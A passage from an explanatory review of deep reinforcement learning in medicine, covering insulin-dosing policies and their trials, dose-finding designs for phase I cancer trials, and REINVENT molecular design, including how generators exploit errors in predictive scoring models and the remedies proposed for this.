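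The reward depends on the glucose level b, here in milligrams per decilitre (18 times the value in mmol/L). Any level below 3.9 mmol/L earns −1. Otherwise

reward = 1 − min(risk, 15.5) / 7.75

risk = 10 · [1.509 · ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

This is the usual form of the risk formula. The published article places a bracket differently, which would give −1 at every glucose level and is presumably a misprint. The reward peaks at 1 at a glucose level of about 6.2 mmol/L, then falls to 0 at 10.0 and to −1 at about 12.1.

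The sudden drop in reward at 3.9 should train the policy to avoid low glucose. But the reward can't fall below −1, so a level of 2.0, which is an emergency, is penalised no more than a level of 3.8. A policy that maximised only this reward might allow a small risk of a very low level to avoid several moderately high ones.

Wang and colleagues reduce this danger by also training the policy to imitate doctors. The training error has one term for rewards in the recorded cases, one for rewards in cases that the patient model generates, and one for the difference from the dose the doctor chose. The imitation term keeps doses within the usual range and probably also keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the patient model, the way a hedging network exploits a false trend in its simulator. But a policy kept close to doctors' choices can't improve on them by much.

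The patient model makes sizeable errors. Its glucose predictions, made up to a day ahead, were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L on one test set and 2.3 on another. If it predicts a normal 5.5, the true level could easily be 3.4. Confounding is probably a smaller problem here than in sepsis, though, because doctors adjust insulin largely based on glucose readings, which the records contain.

### Comparison with physicians and a trial in 16 patients

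To compare RL-DITR with physicians, Wang and colleagues asked three specialists to agree on the right doses for 40 patients. The system's doses differed from the agreed doses by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with four to seven years of experience and 0.95 for senior physicians. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, specialists who didn't know which plan was which preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in 64 per cent of comparisons, and in 66 per cent when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.

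These tests measure expert opinion rather than patients' glucose. Wang and colleagues also report that patients did best when their actual doses were close to the system's, but Gottesman and colleagues produced the same kind of pattern with obviously bad sepsis policies. The off-policy estimates have the weaknesses already described for sepsis.

In a 2022 feasibility trial, RL-DITR recommended insulin doses for 16 patients for up to five days. A physician reviewed the doses twice a day and accepted 90 per cent of them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. Time within the target range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent, while time below it stayed at just over 1 per cent. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or the dangerous combination of high glucose and ketosis.

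These results are encouraging, but the trial had no control group, and doctors had admitted these patients to improve their glucose. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that ordinary adjustments by clinicians would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the same amount it fell in the trial. Seeing no severe events in only 16 patients is also compatible with a true risk of up to 17 per cent per patient.

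### The later trial tested a different system

The same hospital later published a controlled trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to receive doses from an AI system called iNCDSS or from senior physicians. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4 per cent of the time with the system and 73.6 per cent with the physicians. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. Its lower end was above −6, the limit the researchers had set in advance, so the system counted as "not inferior" to the physicians.

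According to the trial's *Study protocol*, iNCDSS uses XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many small decision trees, to mimic senior physicians. It doesn't use reinforcement learning, so the trial doesn't confirm RL-DITR. Readers could easily think it does, because both trials come from the same hospital and share several researchers. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* includes the iNCDSS trial and cautions that "AI-assisted" covers quite different methods.

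The simpler system also did well in its own pilot. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* that average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L in 23 patients over about seven days. The pilots differed in length and patients, so they can't show which system is better, but they give no sign that reinforcement learning added any benefit over imitation.

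Finding out would take a larger trial. Time in range had a standard deviation of about 16.6 percentage points across Ying and colleagues' patients. By the rule of thumb used earlier for random seeds, detecting a 3-point difference between the two systems would take about 490 patients per group.

Reinforcement learning has a smaller role in some trials of insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. Clinical Trials Finder's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists a randomised crossover trial with 16 adults, starting in February 2025. The trial compares an existing pump algorithm with the same algorithm plus a mealtime dose chosen by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* is a call for volunteers for a study of about nine weeks with the same pump algorithm.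 Neither study seems to have published results. Adding a learned dose to a working controller is cautious, because the older algorithm still controls insulin delivery for the rest of the day.

Replacing the controller entirely may bring little clinical benefit. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot in which a neural network kept glucose in range 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for an established controller. The network's main advantage was needing only a sixth of the computation.

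### Does a physician's approval protect patients?

In both Shanghai trials, a physician had to approve the doses. Physicians accepted 752 of the 760 recommendations from iNCDSS, or 99 per cent. This could mean that the advice was nearly always good, or that busy physicians rarely questioned it. The protocol also included a second check, but only after a dangerous reading. If a patient's glucose fell below 3.0 mmol/L or rose above 20.0, two independent senior physicians would review the recommendation, and the patient would leave the study if they disagreed with it.

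Deliberately giving physicians bad advice would test their vigilance more directly. The hospital that developed RL-DITR has completed such a study, according to MedPath's *Explainable Insulin Decision-making System to Assist Physicians in Diabetes Management*. The study compares physicians' decisions when they receive no AI advice, AI doses, AI doses with explanations, or faulty doses with explanations. If results from the last group become public, they will be better evidence of the value of supervision than any acceptance rate.

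### New patients, irregular meals and faulty readings

RL-DITR learned from patients who ate standard hospital meals, and the trial also provided standard meals and scheduled no exercise. Patients at home eat at irregular times and sometimes skip meals. This changes the environment for a frozen policy, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet accounted for it. Before using the system, they added random noise to its data and removed some readings. They also ran it on the records of 27 outpatients. This showed that it could produce recommendations for such patients, but not whether the doses would have worked.

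In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested the effect of new patients much more thoroughly, though only in simulation. They used eight algorithms for "safe" reinforcement learning, which maximise reward while keeping the expected penalty for dangerous events below a limit. The limit applies only under training conditions. They trained each policy on one virtual patient and then tested it on nine others, who absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

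For seven of the eight algorithms, time in range fell by between 8 and 13 percentage points. A version of PPO, for example, fell from 85.3 to 75.2 per cent. The eighth algorithm was below 40 per cent with every patient. Training on a single patient makes this an unusually hard test, whereas RL-DITR trained on thousands. But the result shows that a policy can meet its safety limit in training and fail to meet it with the next patient, even if the algorithm has no fault.

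Kwon and colleagues' remedy is a shield, a separate program that checks the policy's preferred doses before the patient receives one. A neural network forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each dose, and the shield penalises doses whose forecast falls below 4.4 mmol/L. Hypoglycaemia begins at 3.9, which leaves a margin of about 0.5. If the network overestimates glucose by more than this margin in at most 5 per cent of cases, a dose that passes the check has at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding hypoglycaemia over those two hours.

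With the shield, the PPO policy's time in range rose by 8 points for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes and by 14 for those with type 2 and a pump. For patients without a pump, time in range rose by 4 points, but their glucose fluctuated more. A cruder shield with fixed thresholds often made glucose control worse. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that the level fell too low, then recommended food, which sharply raised the level again.

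The shield is itself sensitive to small amounts of input noise, which made it repeatedly recommend unnecessary food when glucose was between 3.3 and 4.4 mmol/L. Kwon and colleagues therefore switched off the forecasts in that range and left the decision to the policy, although a wrong dose is most dangerous there. Below 3.3 mmol/L, a fixed rule takes over, blocking insulin and prescribing carbohydrates.

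The margin may also be too small for real patients. Kwon and colleagues' forecasting network was trained and tested on the same simulator. RL-DITR's patient model, which was trained on real records, had an average error about four times the margin. Its task was harder because it predicted up to a day ahead rather than two hours, but real glucose is surely less predictable than simulated glucose. Kwon and colleagues also warn that a meal not reported to the system could invalidate the forecast.

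Meals also affect how well other policies work. The review *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* describes an experiment on 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, in which reinforcement learning roughly halved a measure of glucose risk compared with standard methods, and the risk fell by a further 24 per cent as meals became more predictable. Some developers design for irregular meals from the start. According to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, one system combines a deep reinforcement learning agent with a separate detector that infers from glucose readings when a patient has eaten.

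### How a dose-finding trial works

In cancer, the learned policies are instead used to choose which dose of a new drug later trials should use. Researchers usually run a phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people, to find the maximum tolerated dose. This is the dose at which the chance of a severe side effect, called a dose-limiting toxicity, is closest to a target such as 30 per cent. They treat patients in small groups, often of three, starting at the lowest dose, and after each group they lower the dose, keep it or raise it. Raising it too quickly harms patients, but if researchers are too cautious, they treat many patients with doses that probably won't help and may recommend too weak a dose.

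A widely used rule, the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), looks only at the share of patients with toxicity at the current dose. According to *Introduction of accelerated BOIN design and facilitation of its application* (2023), with a target of 30 per cent the rule raises the dose if the share is below 0.236 and lowers it if the share is above 0.358. In the standard version, the lower boundary is the share at which a true risk of 18 per cent explains the results exactly as well as a true risk of 30 per cent:

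ln(0.82 / 0.70) / [ ln(0.82 / 0.70) + ln(0.30 / 0.18) ] = 0.236

The upper boundary separates 30 from 42 per cent in the same way. Researchers can turn the boundaries into a table before the trial starts, like this one from *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model-Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (2025):

| Patients treated at this dose | Raise the dose if toxicities number | Lower the dose if toxicities number |
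|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 or more |
| 6 | 1 or fewer | 3 or more |
| 9 | 2 or fewer | 4 or more |
| 12 | 2 or fewer | 5 or more |

One extra toxicity can change the decision because three patients provide little information, a problem any method would face. In December 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared a version of BOIN fit for the purpose of finding the maximum tolerated dose, as long as toxicity increases with the dose, according to *Should the choice of BOIN design parameter p.tox only depend on the target DLT rate?* (2024).

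### Yuan's policy

Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained a neural network to make the same three-way choice. Its inputs are the number of patients who have received each dose, the number who had toxicities at each dose, the target, and the planned size of the trial. BOIN's table uses only the results at the current dose. Yuan trained the network with PPO on simulated trials with 4, 6, 8 or 10 doses and six patients per dose, so the trials had 24 to 60 patients.

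A fixed statistical method, isotonic regression, makes the final recommendation instead of the network. It first corrects results that make a higher dose look safer than a lower one. Suppose 2 of 6 patients had toxicities at the second dose and only 1 of 6 at the third. The method pools these results and assigns both doses a rate of 3 in 12, or 25 per cent. It then picks the dose closest to the target. If the target is 25 per cent, the two doses tie, and the rule takes the higher one. Yuan found that changing how the method breaks ties raised the share of correct recommendations by about 10 percentage points. That is far more than any difference between the learned policy and BOIN, so the tie-breaking rule mattered more than the network did.

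The reward is +1 for a correct final result and −1 for a wrong recommendation, with a penalty of 0.05 for each toxicity along the way. One toxicity therefore counts as much as 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Yuan also trained policies without the penalty, and tried two learning rates for each version. The table shows averages over five seeds, next to BOIN and the continual reassessment method (CRM), which fits a curve to the results at all doses:

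| | Correct selection | Patients at unsafe doses | Toxicities per trial | Trials stopped wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, faster learning | 56.1% | 17.7% | 6.5 | 3.5% |
| Penalty, slower learning | 56.8% | 19.1% | 7.0 | 2.1% |
| No penalty, faster learning | 59.5% | 35.8% | 9.8 | 0.4% |
| No penalty, slower learning | 60.5% | 31.6% | 9.1 | 0.8% |
| BOIN | 58.8% | 28.0% | 8.2 | 0.8% |
| CRM | 59.6% | 28.5% | 8.4 | 0.8% |

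An unsafe dose here is one whose true toxicity risk exceeds the target, even slightly. With the penalty, the policy causes somewhat less toxicity but picks the right dose a little less often and more often stops a trial that had an acceptable dose. Without the penalty, it is slightly more accurate than BOIN but exposes more patients to unsafe doses. Yuan doesn't claim that either version is better than the established rules.

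A sponsor might reasonably prefer the cautious version, which would give unsafe doses to about 7 patients instead of 12 in a trial of 42. But the comparison is not quite fair to BOIN, because Yuan varied the caution of the learned policy but not of BOIN. A BOIN trial with a lower target or narrower limits would also cause fewer toxicities, with some loss of accuracy. To show that the network offers a better trade-off, a researcher would have to compare it with cautious versions of BOIN at equal toxicity.

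### How much the seeds matter

With the penalty and faster learning, the policies trained from the five seeds selected the correct dose in 53.8 to 58.1 per cent of trials. This 4.3-point range is wider than the gap between the average policy and BOIN. The standard error with 5,000 simulated trials is only 0.7 points, so test noise alone doesn't explain the range.

The seeds differed even more in safety. Without the penalty and with faster learning, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.3 points for accuracy and 6.9 points for the share of patients at unsafe doses. Lu and colleagues found something similar in sepsis, where policies with nearly equal estimated values recommended very different treatment. In Yuan's case the reason is fairly clear. When the reward ignores toxicity, a more toxic route to the right dose scores the same as a less toxic one, so the route a policy learns depends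 on chance. The penalty reduced this variation but didn't remove it. Changing the batch size and the amount of exploration didn't produce a setting that was best on every measure.

In dose-finding, a developer can tell which seed is best, as in a game but not in sepsis, by running each policy through thousands of simulated trials. The developer can then keep the policy with the best balance of accuracy and toxicity. The comparison is useful only if the simulated trials resemble the real one, so environment change is a more serious concern than differences between seeds.

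Yuan's tests provide little evidence about that, because they used the same kinds of trials as the training. The penalised policy already did worse than the established rules with 8 and 10 doses. One likely cause is that larger trials have more toxicities, so the penalties add up while the reward for the right answer stays at 1. Yuan has not yet tested numbers of doses that the policy never trained on, such as 5, 7 or 9, or different targets and trial sizes.

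Delayed toxicity is another gap, and probably the most important in practice. Suppose the true risk at a dose is 30 per cent, but a third of the toxicities appear only after the researchers have chosen the next dose. They then see a rate of about 20 per cent, and a rule that should keep the dose raises it. Ordinary BOIN would make this mistake too, but an extension, TITE-BOIN, accounts for patients whose results are incomplete. The learned policy has no equivalent yet, and it also lacks the separate rule against overdosing that the established designs include.

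### Matsuura's approach

Kentaro Matsuura and colleagues proposed deep reinforcement learning for phase I cancer trials in 2023. Matsuura's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Adaptive Allocation using Deep Reinforcement Learning in Dose-Finding Studies* (2023), extended the idea to drugs for other diseases. The method also learns from simulated trials, but it aims directly to maximize the share of correct selections. *RLescalation* (Matsuura, 2025) provides free software that statisticians can use to compute a dose-finding rule for a planned trial.

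A rule made for one trial doesn't need to handle an unfamiliar number of doses, but statisticians have to train it again for each new trial, and each training run may give different results depending on the random seed. Yuan's single policy is meant to cover many trials, but its weaker results with 8 and 10 doses suggest that this breadth reduces performance. Yuan also points out that Matsuura and colleagues' approach ties the choice of doses during the trial to the final recommendation, which makes it harder to tell which of the two caused an error. Aiming only at correct selection may carry the risk that appeared in Yuan's policies without a penalty, but checking this would require testing both methods on the same simulated trials.

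### Is a learned policy worth its variation?

Deep reinforcement learning is probably not yet worth using for ordinary dose-finding. BOIN, CRM and the two other established rules that Yuan tested all selected the correct dose in 59 to 60 per cent of trials. Since such different methods performed almost equally well, the limit is probably the small number of patients, and a cleverer way of choosing doses can't do much about that. BOIN also gives the same answer every time for the same data, and a doctor can check it against a printed table.

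The best argument for a learned policy is that a developer can state what matters, such as how much accuracy is worth giving up to avoid one toxicity, and training can find a rule to match. This could help in trials too complicated for a simple table, such as those that combine drugs or measure how quickly each patient clears the drug. But the simple rules are improving too. *BOIN Designs for Dose Escalation With Selected Dose Combinations* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by current or former statistical and clinical staff of the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, adapts BOIN to drug combinations.

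Insulin dosing offers more room for improvement, because patients differ widely and each one provides new glucose readings every day. A policy that learned from outcomes could in principle do better than the doctors whose decisions it started from. RL-DITR hasn't been shown to do this, and stronger clinical evidence supports a supervised system that copies senior physicians.

A research team that still wanted to use a learned policy for dose-finding could remove much of the uncertainty in advance. Each group of three patients has between 0 and 3 toxicities. In a trial with four doses and eight groups, the policy makes at most seven decisions, so there are at most about 22,000 possible histories. A computer could list the frozen policy's decision for each, and the team could check that it never raises the dose after, say, two toxicities in three patients. With ten doses, there could be more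 than 270 billion histories, and the team would have to add a fixed rule that blocks such increases.

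## Designing drug molecules with a learned score

Unlike the sepsis and dose-finding policies, deep reinforcement learning is already routinely used to design molecules. The best-known program is REINVENT, which researchers at the drug company AstraZeneca introduced in 2017. Klähn, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* that the company uses it in most of its drug discovery programmes. The policy proposes molecules for chemists to make and test, so its decisions never reach a patient directly. The method's main weakness is the reward, which usually comes from a second program that predicts how well a molecule would work.

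### Writing molecules as text

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string. Ethanol is CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen left out. Benzene is c1ccccc1, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. A neural network can therefore write molecules one character at a time, much as a language model writes sentences. The state is the text so far, the action is the next character, and the reward comes when the molecule is complete.

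Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017) describe the first version of REINVENT in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a recurrent network on 1.5 million molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured biological effects. This network, called the prior, learned which characters usually follow one another in text strings that represent molecules. About 94 per cent of the strings it generated were valid molecules, and 90 per cent of those were new.

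The prior writes plausible molecules but doesn't aim for any particular property. The agent starts as an exact copy of it and learns to write molecules with a high score S. For each molecule it writes, REINVENT calculates a target:

target log-likelihood = prior log-likelihood + σ · S

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that a network generates that string, and σ is a constant that sets the weight of the score. Training reduces the squared difference between the target and the agent's log-likelihood.

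Suppose the prior gives a molecule a log-likelihood of −30, σ is 20 and the score is 0.9. The target is −30 + 18 = −12. If the agent currently gives the molecule −25, the squared error is 13² = 169, and the update makes the molecule more likely. At the target, the molecule would be e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times as likely as under the prior. If the score were 0.1, the target would be −28 and the update would make the molecule slightly less likely.

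Like deep hedging, REINVENT needs no value function or bootstrapping.

### What the prior prevents and what it costs

The prior keeps the agent from earning its reward with absurd molecules. Olivecrona and colleagues showed this with a deliberately simple task, which was to write valid molecules without sulphur. They compared REINVENT with an ordinary policy gradient method that used only the score, and with a version that added the prior's log-likelihood to the reward. The averages over three seeds were as follows, with weight and bonds measured on the sulphur-free molecules:

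| | Without sulphur | Molecular weight | Rotatable bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before training | 66% | 371 | 5.4 |
| REINVENT | 98% | 367 | 5.4 |
| Score only | 98% | 585 | 30.0 |
| Score plus prior in the reward | 92% | 232 | 2.8 |

The method that used only the score learned to write long chains of carbon, which satisfy the rule but are useless as drugs. Adding the prior to the reward led to small, simple molecules, because the best strategy was then to write the string with the highest combined reward. REINVENT's molecules resembled the prior's because its target specifies how likely each molecule should be, so it doesn't push the agent towards a single best one.

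The drawback is that the prior pulls the agent towards familiar molecules. In another test, the score measured similarity to celecoxib, a painkiller, and the researchers first removed 1,804 similar molecules from the prior's training data, which lowered celecoxib's log-likelihood from −12.7 to −19.2. The agent still found celecoxib, but later than with the full training data. After 1,000 steps, about a third of its output was celecoxib and another third was a close relative with one fewer methyl group. The relative scored lower (0.74 instead of 1), but the prior gave it a higher log-likelihood, −15.2. With σ at 15, the targets are −19.2 + 15 = −4.2 for celecoxib and −15.2 + 11.1 = −4.1 for the relative, so the agent generated both about equally often.

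A larger σ weakens this pull and the protection it provides. *Reinvent 4* (Loeffler, He and colleagues, 2024) sets σ to 128 by default. The target in the first example would then be −30 + 115 = +85, which no agent can reach, because a probability can't exceed 1 and so its logarithm can't exceed 0. Loeffler and colleagues report that this causes no trouble in practice, but that the choice of σ can greatly affect performance. A bad score can still move the agent far from the prior. In one demonstration, they rewarded molecules about three times as heavy as a typical drug, and the agent soon generated molecules that the prior rated extremely unlikely. When they reversed the reward, the agent returned to small molecules within about 50 steps.

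### Why optimisation finds the errors in a score

The original REINVENT experiments used 384,000 score evaluations to train an agent, according to *Faster and more diverse de novo molecular optimization with double-loop reinforcement learning* (2022). No laboratory could make and test that many molecules for one training run, so developers fit a model to molecules that chemists have already tested and use its predictions as the score.

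Olivecrona and colleagues did this for DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain. The share of molecules that the scoring model predicted to be active rose from 2 to 96 per cent, even when they had removed all known active molecules from the prior's training data. The agent also generated 7 per cent of a set of known active molecules that neither the prior nor the scoring model had seen. This shows that it can find real drug-like compounds, but for most of the others the only evidence of activity was a prediction from the same model whose score the agent had learned to raise.

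Such a model is least reliable for molecules unlike those it learned from. Chemists measure potency on a logarithmic scale called pIC50, where each extra unit means a tenth of the concentration will halve the target's activity. Suppose 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar molecules all have a true value of 6, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the familiar ones and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest prediction will be about 6.6 in the first group and 9.2 in the second. A search for the highest score will select the unfamiliar molecule and overrate its potency by a factor of more than 1,000.

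A hedging network similarly exploits a false trend in its simulator, and a sepsis policy can overestimate the benefit of treatments that few patients received. In REINVENT's case, the chemistry stays the same, so the problem is not a change in the environment.

This can also happen when the score isn't a fitted model. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* gives the example of docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. A generator can raise the docking score by adding long, flexible chains that touch the protein in more places, but these chains make the molecule harder to produce and less able to enter cells. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* adds that a flawed score does less damage when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, because the generator then can't search for the flaws.

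### Is the generator at fault, or the data?

Philipp Renz and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2019 with an experiment on three protein targets: DRD2, EGFR and JAK2. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe it, and dispute its interpretation, in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. Renz's group split the known molecules for each target into two halves and trained three models to predict activity:

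- an optimisation model, trained on the first half, whose score guided the generator
- a model control, trained on the same half with a different random seed
- a data control, trained on the second half

All three were random forests, which score a molecule by the share of their decision trees that classify it as "active". Chemists would normally treat such models as interchangeable. The experiment did not use REINVENT. It generated molecules with a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm, and a recurrent network that repeatedly trained on its own best molecules.

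The optimisation score rose throughout, while the two control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. The generated molecules were also more similar to the first half of the data than to the second. Renz's group concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of a particular model or data set. They suggested stopping when the control scores stop rising, but this means reserving much of the data for the control scores, which makes the optimisation model worse.

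Langevin and colleagues checked whether the three models had agreed before optimisation began. They held back a tenth of the molecules, added close variants of them, and scored them all with each model. On EGFR, the highest scores from the optimisation model were between 0.5 and 0.6, but the data control scored the same molecules below 0.2. A generator that raised the optimisation score without exploiting any flaw in the model would therefore still get a low control score. Across the three targets, the average gap between these two models was about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules.

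This is unsurprising because the data sets are small. The EGFR set had only 842 molecules, 40 of them active, so each model learned from about 20 active examples. Several models can fit so few examples equally well and still disagree about which new molecules are best. The choice of model, even if the models differ only in random seed, then determines what the generator designs. Lu and colleagues had the same difficulty choosing between their sepsis policies.

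Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the models did agree. For the first, they chose 173 chemically similar molecules tested against the enzyme ALDH1 and divided them into closely matched halves. For the second, they kept the JAK2 data but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules in each final branch, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise individual molecules. In both tasks, the control scores stayed close to the optimisation score.

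This is good evidence that a gap between the scores doesn't prove exploitation, but weaker evidence that generators don't exploit errors. Langevin and colleagues concede that generators might do so. In the new tasks, they also started the generators from molecules like those the models had learned from, whereas Renz's group had started from random ChEMBL molecules. Their check on the original tasks was lenient too, because they compared average control scores with a range meant to contain 95 per cent of expected scores, and an average can fall a good deal before it leaves such a range.

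A more recent experiment used REINVENT itself. In *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, Medina and Janet (2026), both at AstraZeneca, trained one model of EGFR activity on 800 molecules to score the agent's molecules and another on about 36,000 as a reference. The scoring model overestimated activity relative to the reference by about 0.9 log units on average, or roughly a factor of eight in concentration. The agent's score rose during training but the reference model's did not rise with it, so the gap grew. The scoring model's estimated uncertainty also rose, so the agent was moving to molecules on which that model had little relevant data. The reference is also only a model, but it was trained on about 45 times as much data.

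The two explanations are therefore compatible. Scarce data create the errors, and optimisation can steer the generator towards them. Better data would help, but developers who can't get them have to constrain the generator.

### Keeping the search where the score is reliable

The most direct restraint is to give unfamiliar molecules no reward. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) do this in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* with a method called DyRAMO, which measures familiarity by comparing lists of structural features. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. A new molecule earns a reward only if, for every model that contributes to the score, it is similar enough to at least one molecule in that model's training data.

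The researchers designed molecules to block EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, last long enough in the body and pass through cell membranes. Each property had its own predictive model and reliability threshold. Thresholds that are too high may leave no molecules that satisfy all three, and low ones give little protection against unreliable predictions, so DyRAMO tries different combinations in search of the best balance between reliability and predicted quality. It selected thresholds of 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane permeability.

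Without thresholds, the generator produced molecules with high predicted values that looked nothing like known EGFR drugs, but with thresholds, many of the molecules contained quinazoline, a ring structure typical of these drugs. When the researchers removed approved EGFR drugs from the models' training data, the generator still produced one of them, gefitinib. This shows that the thresholds don't exclude every good molecule, although gefitinib was presumably easier to find because the data still contained similar molecules. The researchers didn't make or test any of the new molecules.

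DyRAMO requires a lot of computation because each search for thresholds takes 40 complete design runs. It also excludes new kinds of molecules, although finding them is part of the reason for using a generator. Similarity doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction either, since a small change to a molecule can destroy its activity. The thresholds also create a sharp boundary, where a molecule with a similarity of 0.66 can earn a full reward and one with 0.65 earns nothing.

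Medina and Janet instead gave less influence to molecules whose predictions are uncertain. They tested two methods in REINVENT. One adds certainty to the score as a further goal, and the other leaves the score unchanged but gives these molecules less weight in the update. To illustrate the second method, suppose two molecules each have a squared error of 169, and their predictions have uncertainties of 0.5 and 2. Their weights are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/2 = 0.5, which become 1.6 and 0.4 after dividing by their average. The first molecule then contributes about 270 to the total error and the second about 68.

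In the EGFR experiment, weighting the updates raised the share of predicted hits that the reference model confirmed from about 0.5 to 0.75 and nearly doubled the number of confirmed hits. Adding certainty to the score made little difference to either. Medina and Janet suggest that certainty isn't a property anyone wants in a drug, so rewarding it distorts the goal. Combining the two methods worked about as well as weighting alone in the EGFR experiment, but it found fewer hits in an artificial test with known errors because the agent kept returning to the same few structures.

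That artificial test also showed that an agent may avoid unreliable molecules even without a remedy. The researchers added random noise to the score, with more noise for unfamiliar molecules, and the agent moved towards familiar ones, whose rewards were steadier. The agent didn't do this to a useful extent with the real EGFR model. One likely reason is that a fitted model makes the same mistake every time it scores a given molecule, so an agent can learn to depend on the mistake. Weighting can help only if the model's uncertainty is high where its errors are large.

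REINVENT's diversity filter discourages the agent from writing the same kind of molecule repeatedly. It sorts high-scoring molecules by scaffold, the central framework of rings and links. Once it has stored a set number with one scaffold, any more with that scaffold score zero. In the first example, the target would fall from −12 back to the prior's −30. This spreads the risk that the model is wrong about one scaffold, but the agent may have to abandon a good scaffold early. The filter doesn't make the score more accurate, and it could push the agent towards less familiar molecules.

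Klähn and colleagues improve the score itself. In each round, they select 100 promising molecules, use a physical simulation to estimate how strongly each one binds to the target, and retrain the scoring model on the results. The simulations covered about 5,500 molecules and took roughly 46,000 hours of graphics processor time, more than eight hours per molecule. At that rate, simulating all 384,000 molecules of an original REINVENT run would take about 3.2 million hours. The simulations don't depend on similarity to known molecules, so they can correct the model where it has no data. But the simulations are also approximations, and they only estimate binding.

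None of these methods ensures that chemists can make the molecule. Even when the control scores agreed, some of Langevin and colleagues' generated molecules had repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains of sulphur atoms that chemists would not want in a drug. Klähn and colleagues therefore add a program that plans how to make each molecule. Each reaction step multiplies their score by 0.9, so a three-step route scores 0.9³ = 0.73, and the score is divided by ten if the starting materials aren't in stock. They had to introduce this score in a second stage of training because the agent otherwise had difficulty learning.

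### Drug candidates and how far they have got

The most advanced drug that a company attributes to generative AI is probably rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in what it calls the world's first phase III trial of such a drug. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals will receive the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines. But "generative AI" includes methods that don't use reinforcement learning, and the trial can't show whether reinforcement learning contributed to rentosertib's design.

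The clearer examples are at much earlier stages. *Virology-aware artificial intelligence for respiratory antiviral discovery* describes influenza drugs that researchers produced with a reinforcement learning workflow and tested in the laboratory and in living animals. It notes that few other antiviral candidates have comparable evidence. *Applying Deep-Learning-Driven De Novo Design to Hit Identification* describes how the drug discovery company Evotec used its own version of REINVENT to look for molecules that block the adenosine A2A receptor. Hit identification is the search for a first molecule with some activity. Chemists then usually modify that molecule many times, so the drug that enters a trial may differ from the molecule that reinforcement learning supplied.

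Testing limits the harm from a bad score. Chemists have to make the molecule, and it has to work in laboratory and animal tests before anyone gives it to a patient. These tests don't depend on the score, so a molecule that scored well only because of flaws in the scoring model will usually fail early. The policy isn't used after the design stage, so a small change in its inputs can't alter an existing drug. Differences between training runs can even be useful, because a company can collect molecules from many runs and test the most promising ones.

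When the model overrates a molecule, the usual result is wasted work. *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) reports that molecules from these generators often prove inactive once chemists have made and tested them. If Medina and Janet's rates held in the laboratory, a team that wanted 30 active molecules would have to make about 60 with ordinary REINVENT and 40 with weighted updates. It is harder to notice when the model underrates a good molecule, because the agent learns to avoid it and nobody makes or tests it.

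## Drug manufacturing and the rules on models that keep learning

Many modern drugs come from living cells, and researchers have proposed using deep reinforcement learning to control the tanks in which these cells grow. A bad decision by such a controller can spoil a batch meant for patients, whereas a bad molecule from a design program usually fails in the laboratory. Regulators therefore restrict how the software in a drug plant may change. These restrictions raise the question of whether a policy should keep learning once it is in use, which also matters in finance.

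### Feeding a bioreactor

In a fed-batch process, operators add nutrients to a tank of cells (a bioreactor) over several days and collect the product at the end. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that each choice of feed rate affects cell growth and product formation for the rest of the run, which makes feeding a natural problem for reinforcement learning.

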